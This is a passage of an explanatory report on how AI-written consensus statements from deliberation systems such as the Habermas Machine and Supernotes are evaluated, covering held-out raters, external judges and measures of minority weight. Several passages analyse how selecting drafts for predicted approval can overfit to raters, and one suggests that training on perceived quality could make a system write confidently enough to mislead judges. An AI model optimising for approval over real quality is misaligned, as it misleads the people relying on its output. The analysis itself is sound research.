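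A statement can also depend on the members' opinions without combining them well. One published example, which the researchers picked at random from the divided questions, is about whether the government should subsidise house prices. Five people wrote opinions, and one of them opposed subsidies outright. The system's statement is one sentence in favour of subsidies, followed by another member's entire opinion, copied word for word. It keeps the first person singular in a remark about not wanting "a handout to the idle".

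A system that copies participants' opinions is very sensitive to its inputs, and it can't copy an opinion it never received. Copying could therefore contribute to the lower support among excluded people. Taking medians limits this effect, because one delighted author among three or four included members can't move the median very far. But the copied text may also please other included members who share the author's view, and an exclusion test alone doesn't distinguish this from a fair compromise.

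Several features of the experiment affect the size of the gap:

- **The pool.** Excluded members came from the same UK crowdsourcing platform as included members, and did the same task in the same session. Bakker and colleagues suspect that their participants were similar enough to raise baseline agreement. In a more varied public, the gap could well be larger.
- **The rating screen.** Excluded members could see their own opinion and believed that the algorithm had used it. Some may have marked a statement down because it seemed to ignore them, and not because they objected to its position. Someone who read the statement in a local newspaper would have no such grievance.
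- **The number of opinions.** A statement based on three opinions probably fits those three people more closely than a statement based on five fits its five. The normal system reads every opinion, so the gap for its usual statements may be smaller than 0.47.

The reward model's training makes interpretation harder still. Each person in the training sessions rated six statements, of which two used three opinions, two used four and two used five. If omissions were random, the system left out a given member of a five-person group for an average of 1.2 of the six statements, or a fifth of them. The reward model therefore learned partly from ratings by people whose own opinions had been left out, like those of the excluded members in the evaluation. None of these people took part in the evaluation, so the model had no information about the people who would later test it.

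This training could have widened or narrowed the gap. The model could learn to recognise text that suits a person by comparing statements that used her opinion with statements that didn't, and choosing such text would widen the gap. It could also learn what people like even in statements that don't use their opinions, and choosing for that would narrow the gap. The gap might be different in a system whose reward model had learned only from included members.

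The analysis gives the gap only for the full system. Measuring it for the version that writes a single draft, without the selection step, would help separate responsiveness from overfitting. If that version's gap were also about 0.47, the full system's gap would come mainly from writing the statement from the members' opinions, which any mediator has to do. If it were much smaller, the search for high predicted endorsement would cause most of the full system's gap. That wouldn't prove overfitting, since the search may have found a better compromise for the group.

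### Withholding critiques instead of people

The Habermas Machine study contains a related experiment with a different purpose. Members preferred the statements the machine revised after their critiques, but they saw these later and after doing more work. People often value something more because they have put effort into it (effort justification), so the preference did not prove that the critiques had improved the text.

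Tessler and colleagues recruited 245 new people in 50 groups to test this. Participants wrote critiques, then rated and ranked machine-generated statements, some produced using the critiques and some without them. They ranked the statements that used the critiques more favourably, even after the researchers controlled for length (b = 0.34, standard error 0.12).

The coefficient is not a difference in rating points, so it isn't directly comparable to Bakker and colleagues' 0.47. If it is on the log-odds scale, like the coefficients in the study's comparison with human mediators, the odds of a more favourable ranking were about 1.4 times as high.

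| | Opinion exclusion | Critique exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did not receive | One or two members' opinions | Any of the members' critiques |
| Comparison | Different people rating the same statement | The same people judging different statements |
| What stays the same | The text, and the work each person did | The people, their opinions and the work they did |
| What the difference estimates | The effect of having one's own opinion used | The effect of using the critiques' content |

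Of the two experiments, the critique experiment tests its own question more cleanly. The same people judge both kinds of statement after the same amount of work, so neither effort nor differences between people can easily explain the result, which leaves the information in the critiques as the likely explanation. But the machine had used every rater's opinion in both versions, so there were no held-out participants, and the experiment can't show how anyone outside the group would react.

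Like the opinion gap, this result could reflect either overfitting or responsiveness. Critiques give the machine more information about these five people, so the revised statement may suit them better without suiting anyone else better. A separate analysis in the study suggests one way this could happen. The researchers used numerical representations of the texts to estimate how much weight each statement gave to the minority in its group. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their estimated weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

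On the private road, this gave households who disagreed with the first draft more of what they wanted. For the town, it gives extra weight to whoever happened to be in the minority among five people. A view held by one of the five might be held by one resident in 20, or by half the town. Whether the revision expresses the town's position better than the first draft depends on how common the view is, and the group's preference for the revision can't show that.

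### Newer models and larger groups

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the opinion-exclusion test with a model newer than Chinchilla, so the 0.47 figure comes from one system from 2022.

A newer model might follow the members' opinions more closely and produce a larger gap. But a more capable model does not necessarily predict people's reactions better. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their reward model, which they trained on people's rankings, outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model that they only prompted. A system that relies on prompting may be worse at choosing text that suits its members, so it could show a smaller gap than Bakker and colleagues' system without having more support outside the group.

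Newer models can also read far more opinions at once, which makes leaving out one person a weaker test. It removes a fifth of the opinions in a group of five, but only a tenth of one percent in a group of 1,000, where even a very responsive system would write almost the same statement without that person's opinion. Researchers would have to withhold a whole block of opinions, such as those of everyone who drives for a living, and see whether the drivers' ratings fell.

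Leaving out one person at a time would also fail to detect the blandness that Tessler and colleagues warned of in large groups, because the gap in support between included and excluded people would be close to zero whether or not the statement was bland.

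## Do fresh participants feel represented by statements written from other people's views?

A member who rates a statement written without their opinion still belongs to the group and has done the same work as everyone else. Showing the statement to people outside the group is a harder test. Fish and colleagues ran this test in *Generative Social Choice*, using a slate of five statements on abortion policy instead of a single consensus statement.

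### Five statements from 100 opinions

In August 2024 the researchers recruited 100 US residents through Prolific, an online service for paid research participants, and balanced the sample by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants each answered four open questions, such as where their beliefs came from, and then stated their position in exactly three sentences. GPT-4o summarised the answers and drafted statements for clusters of people with similar views. It also predicted how each person would rate each draft, and the procedure used these predictions to pick five statements, each meant to represent 20 people.

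Three of the five statements say nearly the same thing, that abortion should be legal and the decision private. The fourth says abortion is morally wrong and should be illegal in most cases. The fifth rejects abortion as a form of birth control, allows it when the mother's life is in danger or early on in cases of rape or incest, and recommends education to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

For comparison, the researchers put all 100 sets of answers into a single prompt and asked GPT-4o for five statements directly. They then recruited 100 new people in the same way and had them rate all ten statements in random order. Each person answered "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). For each slate, the researchers matched 20 of the new people to each statement and looked at how each person had rated their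 matched statement.

| | Full procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The last row is a partial check for balanced justified representation, which a slate fails only if at least 20 people would be better represented by the same other statement. The researchers looked for such groups using the statements on the other slate. The five people who shared a complaint about the main slate all gave the top rating to a statement that would ban abortion in every case.

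Of the 100 new participants, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the main slate. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 90%. That interval accounts only for chance in who rated the statements. The study produced one slate from one set of 100 people's opinions, and a different 100 people might have led to a better or worse slate. The participants were also younger than the US population.

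The people who supplied the opinions never rated the slate, so the holdout gap can't be calculated. But the scale's maximum is 6, so if they had been matched to statements in the same way, their average rating could have been at most 0.7 points higher than the fresh participants'.

### How choosing among five statements raises the score

The researchers used the new participants' own ratings to match them to statements, assigning 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. They also used those same ratings to measure how well each statement had done.

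Suppose that each of five statements appeals to a random 30% of people, who rate it "excellently" or better, and that liking one has nothing to do with liking another. The chance that a person likes none of them is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so about 83% of people like at least one. A balanced matching could give nearly all of them a statement they like. About 83 in 100 participants would then count as well represented, even though each statement appeals to only 30% of people.

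The real ratings were far from random. For example, the 20 people matched to the anti-abortion statement were very critical of the three statements in favour of legal abortion. Matching people to statements they rate highly is partly legitimate with a slate, since nobody expects one statement to represent both sides, but it is harder to defend when the statements are nearly identical. A supporter of legal abortion rated three almost identical statements, and the matching tended to give her whichever she happened to rate highest. If her ratings of the three varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest would exceed her average by about 0.4 points. The limit of 20 people per statement makes the effect somewhat smaller, because not everyone can be matched to their favourite.

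Researchers could avoid this by having people rate every statement twice, then matching them on the first rating and reporting the second. They could also ask the new participants to write down their positions beforehand and match them on those.

The single-prompt slate is a useful comparison because it went through the same matching. 78 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by it, so the full procedure added six people in 100. If separate samples had rated the two slates, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +17 percentage points. The interval is probably narrower because the same people rated both, but a difference of six people is small.

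Both slates drew on the 100 opinions, so comparing them can't show whether those opinions mattered. Testing that would require a slate written without them. The first survey included five suitable statements that GPT-4o wrote before anyone responded, but the new participants did not rate them. If they had rated such a slate almost as highly, the 84 would be weak evidence that the system had learned anything from its participants.

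The study shows that five statements can cover most people's views on abortion, which is easier than writing one statement that they all accept. The 84 is therefore also not evidence of support for a consensus. The new participants' average rating across all ten statements was 2.74, between "moderately" and "well", but most of the ten took one side, so this average doesn't estimate how a consensus statement would do either.

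### The scale and the definition of representation

Fish and colleagues used an unbalanced scale so that people who broadly agreed with a statement could distinguish it from one that matched their views in detail. Four of the seven answers, from "well" upwards, are favourable, and "well" is the midpoint. This sets a high standard for "exceptionally". The finding that only one person felt less than "well" represented is also weaker than it sounds, because a lukewarm rater may choose "well" as the middle option. The overall average of 2.74 suggests that people were at least willing to use the lower half of the scale. Ratings on this scale aren't comparable with the agreement ratings in the DeepMind studies, where the midpoint is neutral.

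According to the instructions participants received, an ideal summary captures all their thoughts on abortion, includes their reasons, and is "concrete and actionable". A participant therefore had a reason to rate a vague statement lower even if she agreed with every word.

The definition of representation was also a precaution against vagueness. Suppose a slate has room for two statements and must represent two people. Each person has a tailored statement that she values at 3 and the other person values at 0. Both people also value two blander statements at 2 each.

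| How a person's representation is counted | Two tailored statements | Two bland statements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the whole slate | 3 | 4 |
| Her assigned statement only | 3 | 2 |

Adding up a person's ratings makes the bland pair win, which is why Fish and colleagues count only the assigned statement.

The resulting slate is still vague in places. The anti-abortion statement allows exceptions "under specific circumstances" without naming them, and none of the five statements gives a time limit in weeks or trimesters. About eight of the 100 source participants had felt closest to an example statement that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, but the slate has no obvious equivalent of that statement. The single-prompt slate is more specific. One of its statements would make abortion legal at all stages of pregnancy, another would ban it in all cases,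 and a third would allow it up to a point such as the first or second trimester.

The new participants nevertheless rated the looser slate slightly higher. Looseness and the balance of positions may each have helped, and the ratings alone can't separate their effects. About six in ten Americans think abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and three of the main slate's five statements took that side.

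### An easier topic

In an earlier, 2023 version of *Generative Social Choice*, the researchers asked how far chatbots should adapt their answers to individual users. They wrote five statements based on 100 people's opinions and had 100 new people rate them on a five-point scale. Of the new participants, 93 felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented, including 75 who felt "perfectly" represented. The researchers used each person's own ratings to assign them a statement, and nobody preferred another of the five to the one they were assigned.

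Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data, which few people oppose. Before seeing any responses, GPT-4 had also written an example statement that chatbots should always offer an opt-out from personalisation. Of the 100 source participants, 49 said that this single statement captured their opinion "perfectly", even though it used nobody's opinions and there was no matching to raise the score. High ratings were evidently easy to get on this topic, so the 93 is weaker evidence than the 84.

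### Does picking the best draft help with strangers?

Neither version of the study isolates the effect of choosing the draft with the highest predicted ratings, but a study of fact-checking does. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets contributors propose short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note, and an algorithm gives high scores to notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. X displays a note when its score passes 0.4.

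De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, combined several proposed notes into one that would appeal across political divides. For each post:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 100 candidates from the existing notes.
2. Filters remove candidates that are biased or speculative, introduce new links, or exceed 280 characters.
3. A model trained on 2.1 million past ratings predicts how a random "jury" of contributors would rate each remaining candidate.
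4. The Community Notes algorithm turns the predictions into a score, and the highest-scoring candidate wins.

The design resembles that of the DeepMind systems but uses 100 candidates instead of 16. To test it, the researchers recruited 42 US adults through a survey service, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. These people had not supplied the notes or the ratings used to train the model. Each read 12 posts and compared the winning Supernote with the best existing note, without knowing which was which.

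They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time (confidence interval 71% to 79%). In a follow-up, 20 more people compared Supernotes with candidates picked at random from the same 100, and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time (57% to 66%). This second result is more informative about endorsement overfitting, because if selection had only exploited the predictor's errors, these people would have chosen the Supernote about half the time. Some of the gain from selection therefore carried over to people the predictor had never seen, though the filters may explain part of it. When both texts drew on the same source notes, the figure was 59.1%, with a confidence interval whose lower bound was 50%.

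The scores also show signs of the optimiser's curse. The researchers used only posts with a predicted score above 0.4, so the average prediction must also have been above 0.4, but the average score from the new participants' ratings was 0.32. That is better than the 0.24 for the best existing notes, but below the level at which X displays a note. Some drop was likely because the researchers had used the predictor's scores to choose the prompt, the winning candidate and the posts. The raters also differed from the simulated jury, because they were paid recruits, about five per post, while the model predicted the reactions of the platform's volunteers. The study can't separate these causes.

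This result applies only partly to consensus statements, because finding a note helpful is different from accepting a position. A rater can find a note helpful because it cites a court ruling she hadn't heard of, whatever she thinks about the policy. De and colleagues found the largest advantages in important context and source quality, which a vague text would lack.

### When are the raters really new?

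Studies of this kind often report high public support without making clear whether the public had already helped write the text. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. They used collective dialogues, online discussions in which software looks for points that people on different sides support. GPT-4 turned these points into policy clauses, and experts and members of the public helped refine the draft before a final vote. The process involved more than 1,500 people, took two weeks and cost around $10,000.

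Support for the three sets of guidelines was between 75% and 81%, and at least 70% in every group by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. This is good evidence that support did not depend on one part of the public. It is evidence about fresh participants only if the final voters had taken no part in the earlier rounds, and the paper's abstract does not distinguish new voters from returning ones. The breakdown by party can't show whether fresh participants would be as supportive, because people in either party who helped write a policy may like it more than those who didn't.

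Live platforms can supply far more raters than an experiment. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) draws on 108,169 ratings of AI-written and human-written Community Notes, from 42,521 contributors, about a thousand times as many as in the Supernotes experiment. But contributors choose which notes to rate, so each note's raters are not a random sample of any population.

Contributors who rate a note may also have influenced its text. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which the language model Grok drafts a note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how the system then revises the draft using contributors' ratings and written suggestions. In this report's terms, these contributors are included participants, so their ratings of the final version can't serve as a holdout.

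A less obvious overlap arises when a system learns from the whole community. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) presents an AI writer in which contributors guide both the model's training and its inputs, so that the notes suit "community taste and demand". Human raters then decide which notes X displays. A rater may never have seen a particular note before, but the writer has already adapted to people like her. Her rating can help show that a note suits one set of contributors better than another, but not that the whole community likes something it shouldn't.

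According to the paper, AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of notes that contributors rated helpful and X showed widely. Most of the AI-written notes in this group were on posts for which no human had proposed a note. The growth is therefore mainly evidence that AI writers cover more posts, and only weak evidence that their notes are better.

### Why strangers may give lower ratings without any overfitting

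In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens, chosen largely by lot, whether it should change its electoral system. They spent most of the year studying the alternatives, holding public hearings and debating. They then voted 146 to 7 to recommend a form of the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates. In a referendum in May 2005, the proposal won 57.7% of the vote, short of the 60% it needed.

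About 95% of the voting members supported the proposal, against 58% of the voters. No reward model was involved, and nobody had generated drafts and kept the one that the members would rate highest. The difference has several more ordinary explanations:

- **Learning.** The members had spent months finding out how the system worked and what was wrong with the existing one. Most voters had not, and a complicated proposal looks riskier to someone who hasn't studied it.
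- **Effort justification.** The members had put most of a year's work into the proposal.
- **Ownership.** The members had heard each other's objections and had seen the proposal take shape, so they may have felt that it was theirs.
- **Self-selection.** People who accept an invitation to work on electoral reform may be less attached to the existing system than people who decline.

If learning explains most of the gap, the members' verdict may be the better guide to the proposal's quality, though the referendum better shows whether the public accepts it. A holdout gap in a study of consensus statements is ambiguous in the same way. A group that has discussed speed limits for two hours might support a 20 mph zone because it has seen the accident figures, and someone outside the group who rejects the zone might change her mind after seeing them too.

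Taking part doesn't always raise ratings. Someone who has just carefully written out her own views may notice more of what a statement leaves out. In the chatbot study, Fish and colleagues warn against comparing the two samples' ratings directly, because the source participants had spent considerable time on scenarios and written answers, while the new participants had read only an introduction. They don't say which way this would shift the ratings.

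The effect probably depends on the topic as well. Most Americans already have a view on abortion, so fresh participants need little preparation to judge a statement about it, but few people have a settled view on how to transfer votes between candidates. The high ratings from fresh participants in the abortion study may therefore not carry over to the technical questions on which councils and governments often convene assemblies.

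Researchers can separate some of these effects by adding more groups of raters. Suppose group A's discussion leads to a statement about speed limits. Group B has the same kind of discussion, but the system never sees its opinions. Two samples of strangers also rate the statement, one of them after reading the information that the groups received. Nobody learns whose opinions the statement came from. With invented ratings, the results might look like this:

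| Raters of group A's statement | Average rating | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5.6 | |
| Group B | 5.2 | 0.4, from the use of A's opinions |
| Informed strangers | 4.9 | 0.3, from taking part |
| Uninformed strangers | 4.5 | 0.4, from the information |

Of the 1.1-point gap between the first and last rows, at most 0.4 points could come from tailoring the statement to group A, and some of that might be the responsiveness that a group wants from its own statement. Researchers who measured only those two rows might attribute the whole gap to overfitting.

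The design needs many participants because each drop is smaller than the total drop. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation, detecting a drop of 0.4 takes about 220 people in each of the two rows, and detecting a drop of 0.3 takes about 390. For groups A and B, that means dozens of separate discussions.

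## What did external judges find in the Habermas Machine study?

In the experiment comparing the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues asked external judges about the quality of the writing and its fairness to the group.

### The contest with human mediators

The experiment had 439 participants in 75 groups of about six. The researchers randomly picked a mediator from each group, trained her to write group statements, and promised her a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. The bonuses could raise her pay by up to about half. The other members privately wrote opinions on four questions in turn, and for each question they saw one statement from their mediator and one from the machine. Without a critique phase, neither the mediator nor the machine could revise a statement in response to objections.

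Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage. In a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and groups, the estimate was 57.5%, with a confidence interval of 53.5% to 61.4%, entirely above 50%.

Members also rated the machine's statements higher than human statements for endorsement (odds ratio 1.36) and quality (odds ratio 1.54). If half of the endorsement ratings for human statements were "agree" or better, about 58% of those for the machine's statements would be. If half of the quality ratings for human statements reached a given level, about 61% of those for the machine's statements would reach it.

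The machine's statements were about 20% longer than the human ones, averaging 125.9 words against 105, although the researchers had refined the task over several pilots to encourage longer human statements. The machine's advantage in endorsement remained after they controlled for length. They do not make the same claim about quality, so length may explain more of the machine's advantage in quality.

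Writing the preferred statement did not necessarily bring a group closer together. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds that the human mediators won, Tessler and colleagues found that members' views converged about as much as they did with the machine.

### Nine ratings from people outside the groups

The external judges were 155 people in a separate cohort. Five of them rated each statement, on nine dimensions in all. The article reports these results, where b is the estimated difference between the machine's statements and the mediators':

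| Dimension | Machine compared with mediators | b | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | Higher | 0.449 | 0.001 |
| Illogical | Lower | −0.26 | 0.022 |
| Captures the majority's view | Higher | 0.225 | 0.037 |
| Represents the writer's own opinion | Lower | −0.226 | 0.028 |
| Fair summary of the opinions | No statistical difference | | |
| Includes the minority's view | No statistical difference | | |
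| Polarising | No statistical difference | | |

If these coefficients come from the same kind of model as the members' ratings, the coefficient for clarity and informativeness corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.57, close to the members' 1.54 for quality. The match may be a coincidence, since the questions differed. But the external judges, whose own opinions were not at issue, also favored the machine's statements, which makes it less likely that members rated those statements highly for quality only because they agreed with them.

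The article gives a single coefficient for "clearer and more informative". Because a text can be clear without being informative, readers can't tell from this figure how much each quality contributed.

If no real differences existed and the nine tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one P value below 0.05. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by nine, giving about 0.0056. Only the result for clarity and informativeness meets that standard. Each published P value matches what its z score gives for a single test (a z score of 3.26, for example, gives P = 0.001), so the published values don't already include a correction.

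The other three results still provide some evidence of a difference. If the nine tests were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of four or more P values below 0.05 would be less than one in a thousand. But the ratings are unlikely to be independent, since a judge who likes a text tends to rate it higher on everything. The results are therefore better evidence of a general preference for the machine's statements than of separate claims about logic, the majority's view and the writer's neutrality.

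### Did the judges find the machine fairer?

Tessler and colleagues write in the article's opening summary that the machine's statements received "higher ratings from external judges for quality, clarity, informativeness, and perceived fairness". Their results don't support the claim about fairness. On the most direct question about it, whether the statement was a fair summary of the opinions, they found no statistical difference between the machine's statements and the mediators'.

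"Perceived fairness" may refer to the finding that the machine's statements seemed less like the writer's own opinion. That is closer to impartiality than to fairness, since an impartial mediator can still leave somebody out. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as "perceived as more impartial", which fits the ratings better, although the impartiality result doesn't meet the Bonferroni threshold either. The result on the majority's view doesn't establish fairness, because a statement that captures the majority better without covering the minority any better is not obviously fairer.

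The abstract is also imprecise about who gave the ratings. Tessler and colleagues write there that participants rated the machine's statements as "more informative, clear, and unbiased". In the results, the ratings of clarity, informativeness and the writer's neutrality came from the third-party raters. "Participants" may include these raters, but a reader of the abstract could easily conclude that the groups themselves found the statements unbiased.

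The ratings show no statistically significant difference in fairness between the machine and the mediators, but they are compatible with a moderate difference in either direction. The standard errors on the other dimensions are between 0.10 and 0.14. If the standard error for fairness was 0.11 and the machine's true advantage was 0.225, the same as its estimated advantage on the majority's view, the test would have missed that advantage nearly half the time.

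### Which questions require the source opinions?

A judge needs to read the source opinions to decide whether a statement summarizes them fairly, though not to decide whether it is clear. Suppose one of the five members in the speed-limit group asks the council to spend its money on cycle lanes instead. A statement that some members want lower limits and others worry about journey times would sound balanced, and only a judge who had read the opinions could notice that it left out the cycle lanes.

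The judges in this study probably read the opinions. The article's methods summary says they assessed "transcript quality", and they could hardly have answered the questions about majority and minority views without reading the opinions. However, the article does not specify what the judges saw, or whether the researchers controlled for length in the judges' ratings as they did in the members'.

A length control would also be harder to interpret here. An extra 21 words are enough to add another reason or proposal, so a longer statement may deserve a higher mark for informativeness, and the control would take away some of that deserved credit. Giving the mediators and the machine the same word limit would be a cleaner test.

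The judges' clearest preference was for the machine's writing, which they could assess from the statement alone. On the three questions that required the members' opinions, they rated the machine's statements slightly better at capturing the majority's view, but not detectably better at being fair or including the minority. The evidence that the machine wrote better than the mediators is therefore stronger than the evidence that it treated the members more fairly.

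Reading the opinions is manageable for a small group. The opinions averaged 65 words, so five of them and two statements come to about 560 words. A thousand opinions would come to 65,000 words, the length of a short novel. Tessler and colleagues point out that when a statement is based on 1,000 opinions, it is hard to check even whether the machine made up some of the views in it.

They propose building such a statement in stages. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each of 100 virtual tables of ten people, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. A judge could then compare each of the 111 statements with only ten shorter texts.

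Omissions can still accumulate over the three stages. If each stage keeps a minority's point 90% of the time, the point survives all of them only 73% of the time. A judge who compares the final statement with the ten cluster statements can't detect what was lost earlier, so someone also has to check a sample of the tables.

### Measuring the minority's weight in the text

Tessler and colleagues also assessed fairness without relying on anyone's impression. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (768 in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The procedure has three steps:

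1. For each question, the researchers embed a sentence in favour, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes," and a sentence against. The line between these two points is the position axis.
2. They project every opinion and every group statement onto this axis, which gives each text a score for how far it leans towards yes or no.
3. They estimate the mix of majority and minority opinions that best reproduces the statements' scores. The share of the mix that comes from minority opinions is the minority's weight.

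For example, suppose three members favour a tax rise and have an average score of 0.6, while two oppose it and have an average score of −0.4. The group statement scores 0.2. The minority's weight w then satisfies

$$0.6\,(1-w) - 0.4\,w = 0.2,$$

so w is 0.4. The minority makes up two-fifths of the group, so its weight is exactly proportional. In practice, the researchers estimate the weight from many groups at once, separately for each kind of split, and then average the results.

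This method gave a proportional minority weight of 0.29 for the initial statements and 0.36 for the revised ones. The scores of 96% of the machine's statements lay between the most extreme opinions in the group.

The scores capture people's positions only roughly. They correlated at 0.64 with the members' own ratings of their positions, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of analysis "pretty ad hoc", while acknowledging that finding ways to demonstrate neutrality is important.

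The embedding measure shows which way a statement leans, whereas the judges considered whether it included the minority's view. A statement that sets out both sides' reasons can score 0.2, but so can one that mildly supports the tax rise and mentions no objection. The minority's weight would be 0.4 in both cases, although only the first statement includes the minority's view.

A compromise that none of the members proposed is also hard to place on the axis. *habermas machine* describes a session about whether voting should be compulsory. The machine's statement mostly opposed compulsion but suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which no member had mentioned. The axis can show that the statement leans against compulsory voting, but not whether the turnout suggestion answers the concerns of those who wanted compulsion. One member still disagreed at the end.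 Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that common ground often involves new ideas that are more than a mix of the original opinions.

There are further reasons why the minority weight can't settle the question on which the judges saw no difference:

- **Comparison.** The published weights describe the machine's statements. Without the same figures for the human mediators, they can't show that the machine was fairer.
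- **Stage.** The contest had no critique phase, so the weight of 0.36 doesn't apply to the statements that the judges rated.
- **Averaging.** An average weight can be proportional even if the individual statements are not. If half the statements ignored the minority and the other half gave it twice its share, the average could still be 0.29.

The result also depends on who counts as a minority. Tessler and colleagues divided members by which side of neutral they were on, so someone who favours a tax rise for an unusual reason is in the majority if most of the group also favours it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) shows how much such definitions can matter. Its researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They identified one minority by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and another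 by using software to find opinions with unusual content.

On each question, fewer than 10% of the people in either of the two minorities were in both. AI-written summaries generally represented both minorities less well than they represented other people, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a trained model gave these scores, not human judges. A summary could thus represent supporters and opponents of tariffs proportionately and still neglect people who feel alone in their view or who have an unusual argument.

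Tessler and colleagues also used the position scores to check whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority. They found no association (b = 0.058, P = 0.37). This is some evidence that the machine didn't move people towards the majority's position just by repeating it, though errors in the scores would make a real association harder to detect.

### No stake in the outcome

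A judge from outside the group has no stake in which member the statement favours and no effort of her own to justify. If she has read all the opinions, she can notice omissions that the members can't, but she may misjudge how much they matter. For example, a member may not mind a statement that omits her remark about road signs, but reject one that omits her request for a crossing outside her child's school. A judge who reads both in a short paragraph may treat them as equally important.

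External judges may also have their own opinions on the question, even though they have no stake in the group. The DeepMind questions covered subjects such as taxation and privatising the health service, on which many UK residents hold firm views. A judge who opposes privatisation might find a statement in its favour less logical or more polarising than one against it. Both statements in a pair came from the same group's opinions, so some of this bias would cancel out, but some would remain if one statement leaned further towards one side than the other did.

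Researchers can test for this by recording the judges' own views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, each of 4,500 raters wrote an opinion on the question before rating an AI-written summary on a five-point scale. They rated how well it represented their opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy. The researchers can therefore check whether people find a summary more neutral when it supports their side.

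These raters combine the roles of fresh participant and external judge. They can report whether a summary represents them without reading the source opinions, which makes the method practical for large deliberations. However, they may miss an omission that affects only a few contributors. Each summary in the study had six raters. If one person in 20 holds a particular view, there is a 74% chance that none of six randomly chosen raters holds it.

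### Polished writing can impress judges too

External judges may reward a statement for sounding authoritative. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), language models wrote in more or less assertive styles, and paid online raters looked for errors. The raters were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. They were also less likely to report errors in more complex text, though this effect was weaker.

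The study concerned factual errors, not omitted opinions, so it doesn't prove that judges of consensus statements make the same mistake. But the tasks are similar. A judge has to keep several opinions in mind while reading a fluent paragraph, and a confident "we all agree" could plausibly make her less likely to go back and check them.

This is a particular concern with the Habermas Machine because Tessler and colleagues trained it partly on people's impressions of quality. According to *habermas machine*, they used statements as training examples for the writing model only if participants had rated them above 5 out of 7 for quality on average. They also trained the reward model to predict quality ratings, alongside its main task of predicting members' preferences.

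Although the external judges were new, they rated something close to one of the system's training targets. Their ratings show that the machine's advantage in perceived quality extends beyond the people who supplied the training ratings, but not that perceived quality matches real quality. If most people overrate confident prose, training would have made the machine more likely to write confidently, and new judges would overrate its statements too.

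More demanding questions could reduce this problem. Researchers could show judges one opinion at a time and ask them to mark the words in the statement that reflect it, rather than asking whether the statement is fair overall. Fluent writing wouldn't help a statement if the judge couldn't find any words to mark. Judges with relevant expertise, such as professional mediators, might also be less easily impressed, though they would cost more and could have habits of their own.

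### What a comparison with amateurs can show

The human mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers trained for the task, so *habermas machine* is wrong to call them untrained. Tessler and colleagues describe them as "nonprofessional". The judges' ratings therefore show that the machine wrote more clearly and informatively than motivated amateurs, but not how it compares with professional mediators.

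The format would also have limited a professional mediator. Mediators normally ask questions, find out which demands matter most and test possible compromises with each side. In this experiment, the human mediators wrote a single statement from a few short paragraphs. The machine worked under the same restriction, so the comparison was a fair test of writing, but it left out many of the skills mediation requires.

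The machine also had the advantage of speed, regardless of how the judges rated its statements. It produced them in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. An organiser with hundreds of groups might not be able to employ enough professional mediators, even if they wrote better statements.

Human mediators earned the bonus when the group preferred their statement, so their statements, like the machine's, were written to win the members' approval. The judges' comparison could therefore miss endorsement overfitting. If writing for approval makes statements less fair, it may have done so to both the human and the machine statements, and the comparison would show little or no difference. The researchers could have tested this by paying some mediators for accuracy instead and asking the judges to compare the two kinds of human statement.

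Researchers could also ask judges to rate the machine's drafts with and without its selection step, a simulated election. Tessler and colleagues report that this step contributed most to the members' endorsement. If it also raised the judges' ratings of fairness and informativeness, the step would be selecting better statements. If it raised only endorsement, the gain would come from something that judges don't recognise as quality. The selected statements might still legitimately fit what the members want, but this result would be a reason to test the same drafts on held-out participants.

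## Can outsiders detect vagueness if they like it too?

Suppose a council is choosing between two systems for writing statements about speed limits. The first tends to write specific statements, such as a call for 20 mph zones near schools. The second tends to write vague ones about keeping everyone safe and being fair to drivers. Each system's group rates its own statement, and fresh participants rate both. With invented ratings on a seven-point scale, the results might look like this:

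| Statement | Included participants | Fresh participants | Holdout gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Vague | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

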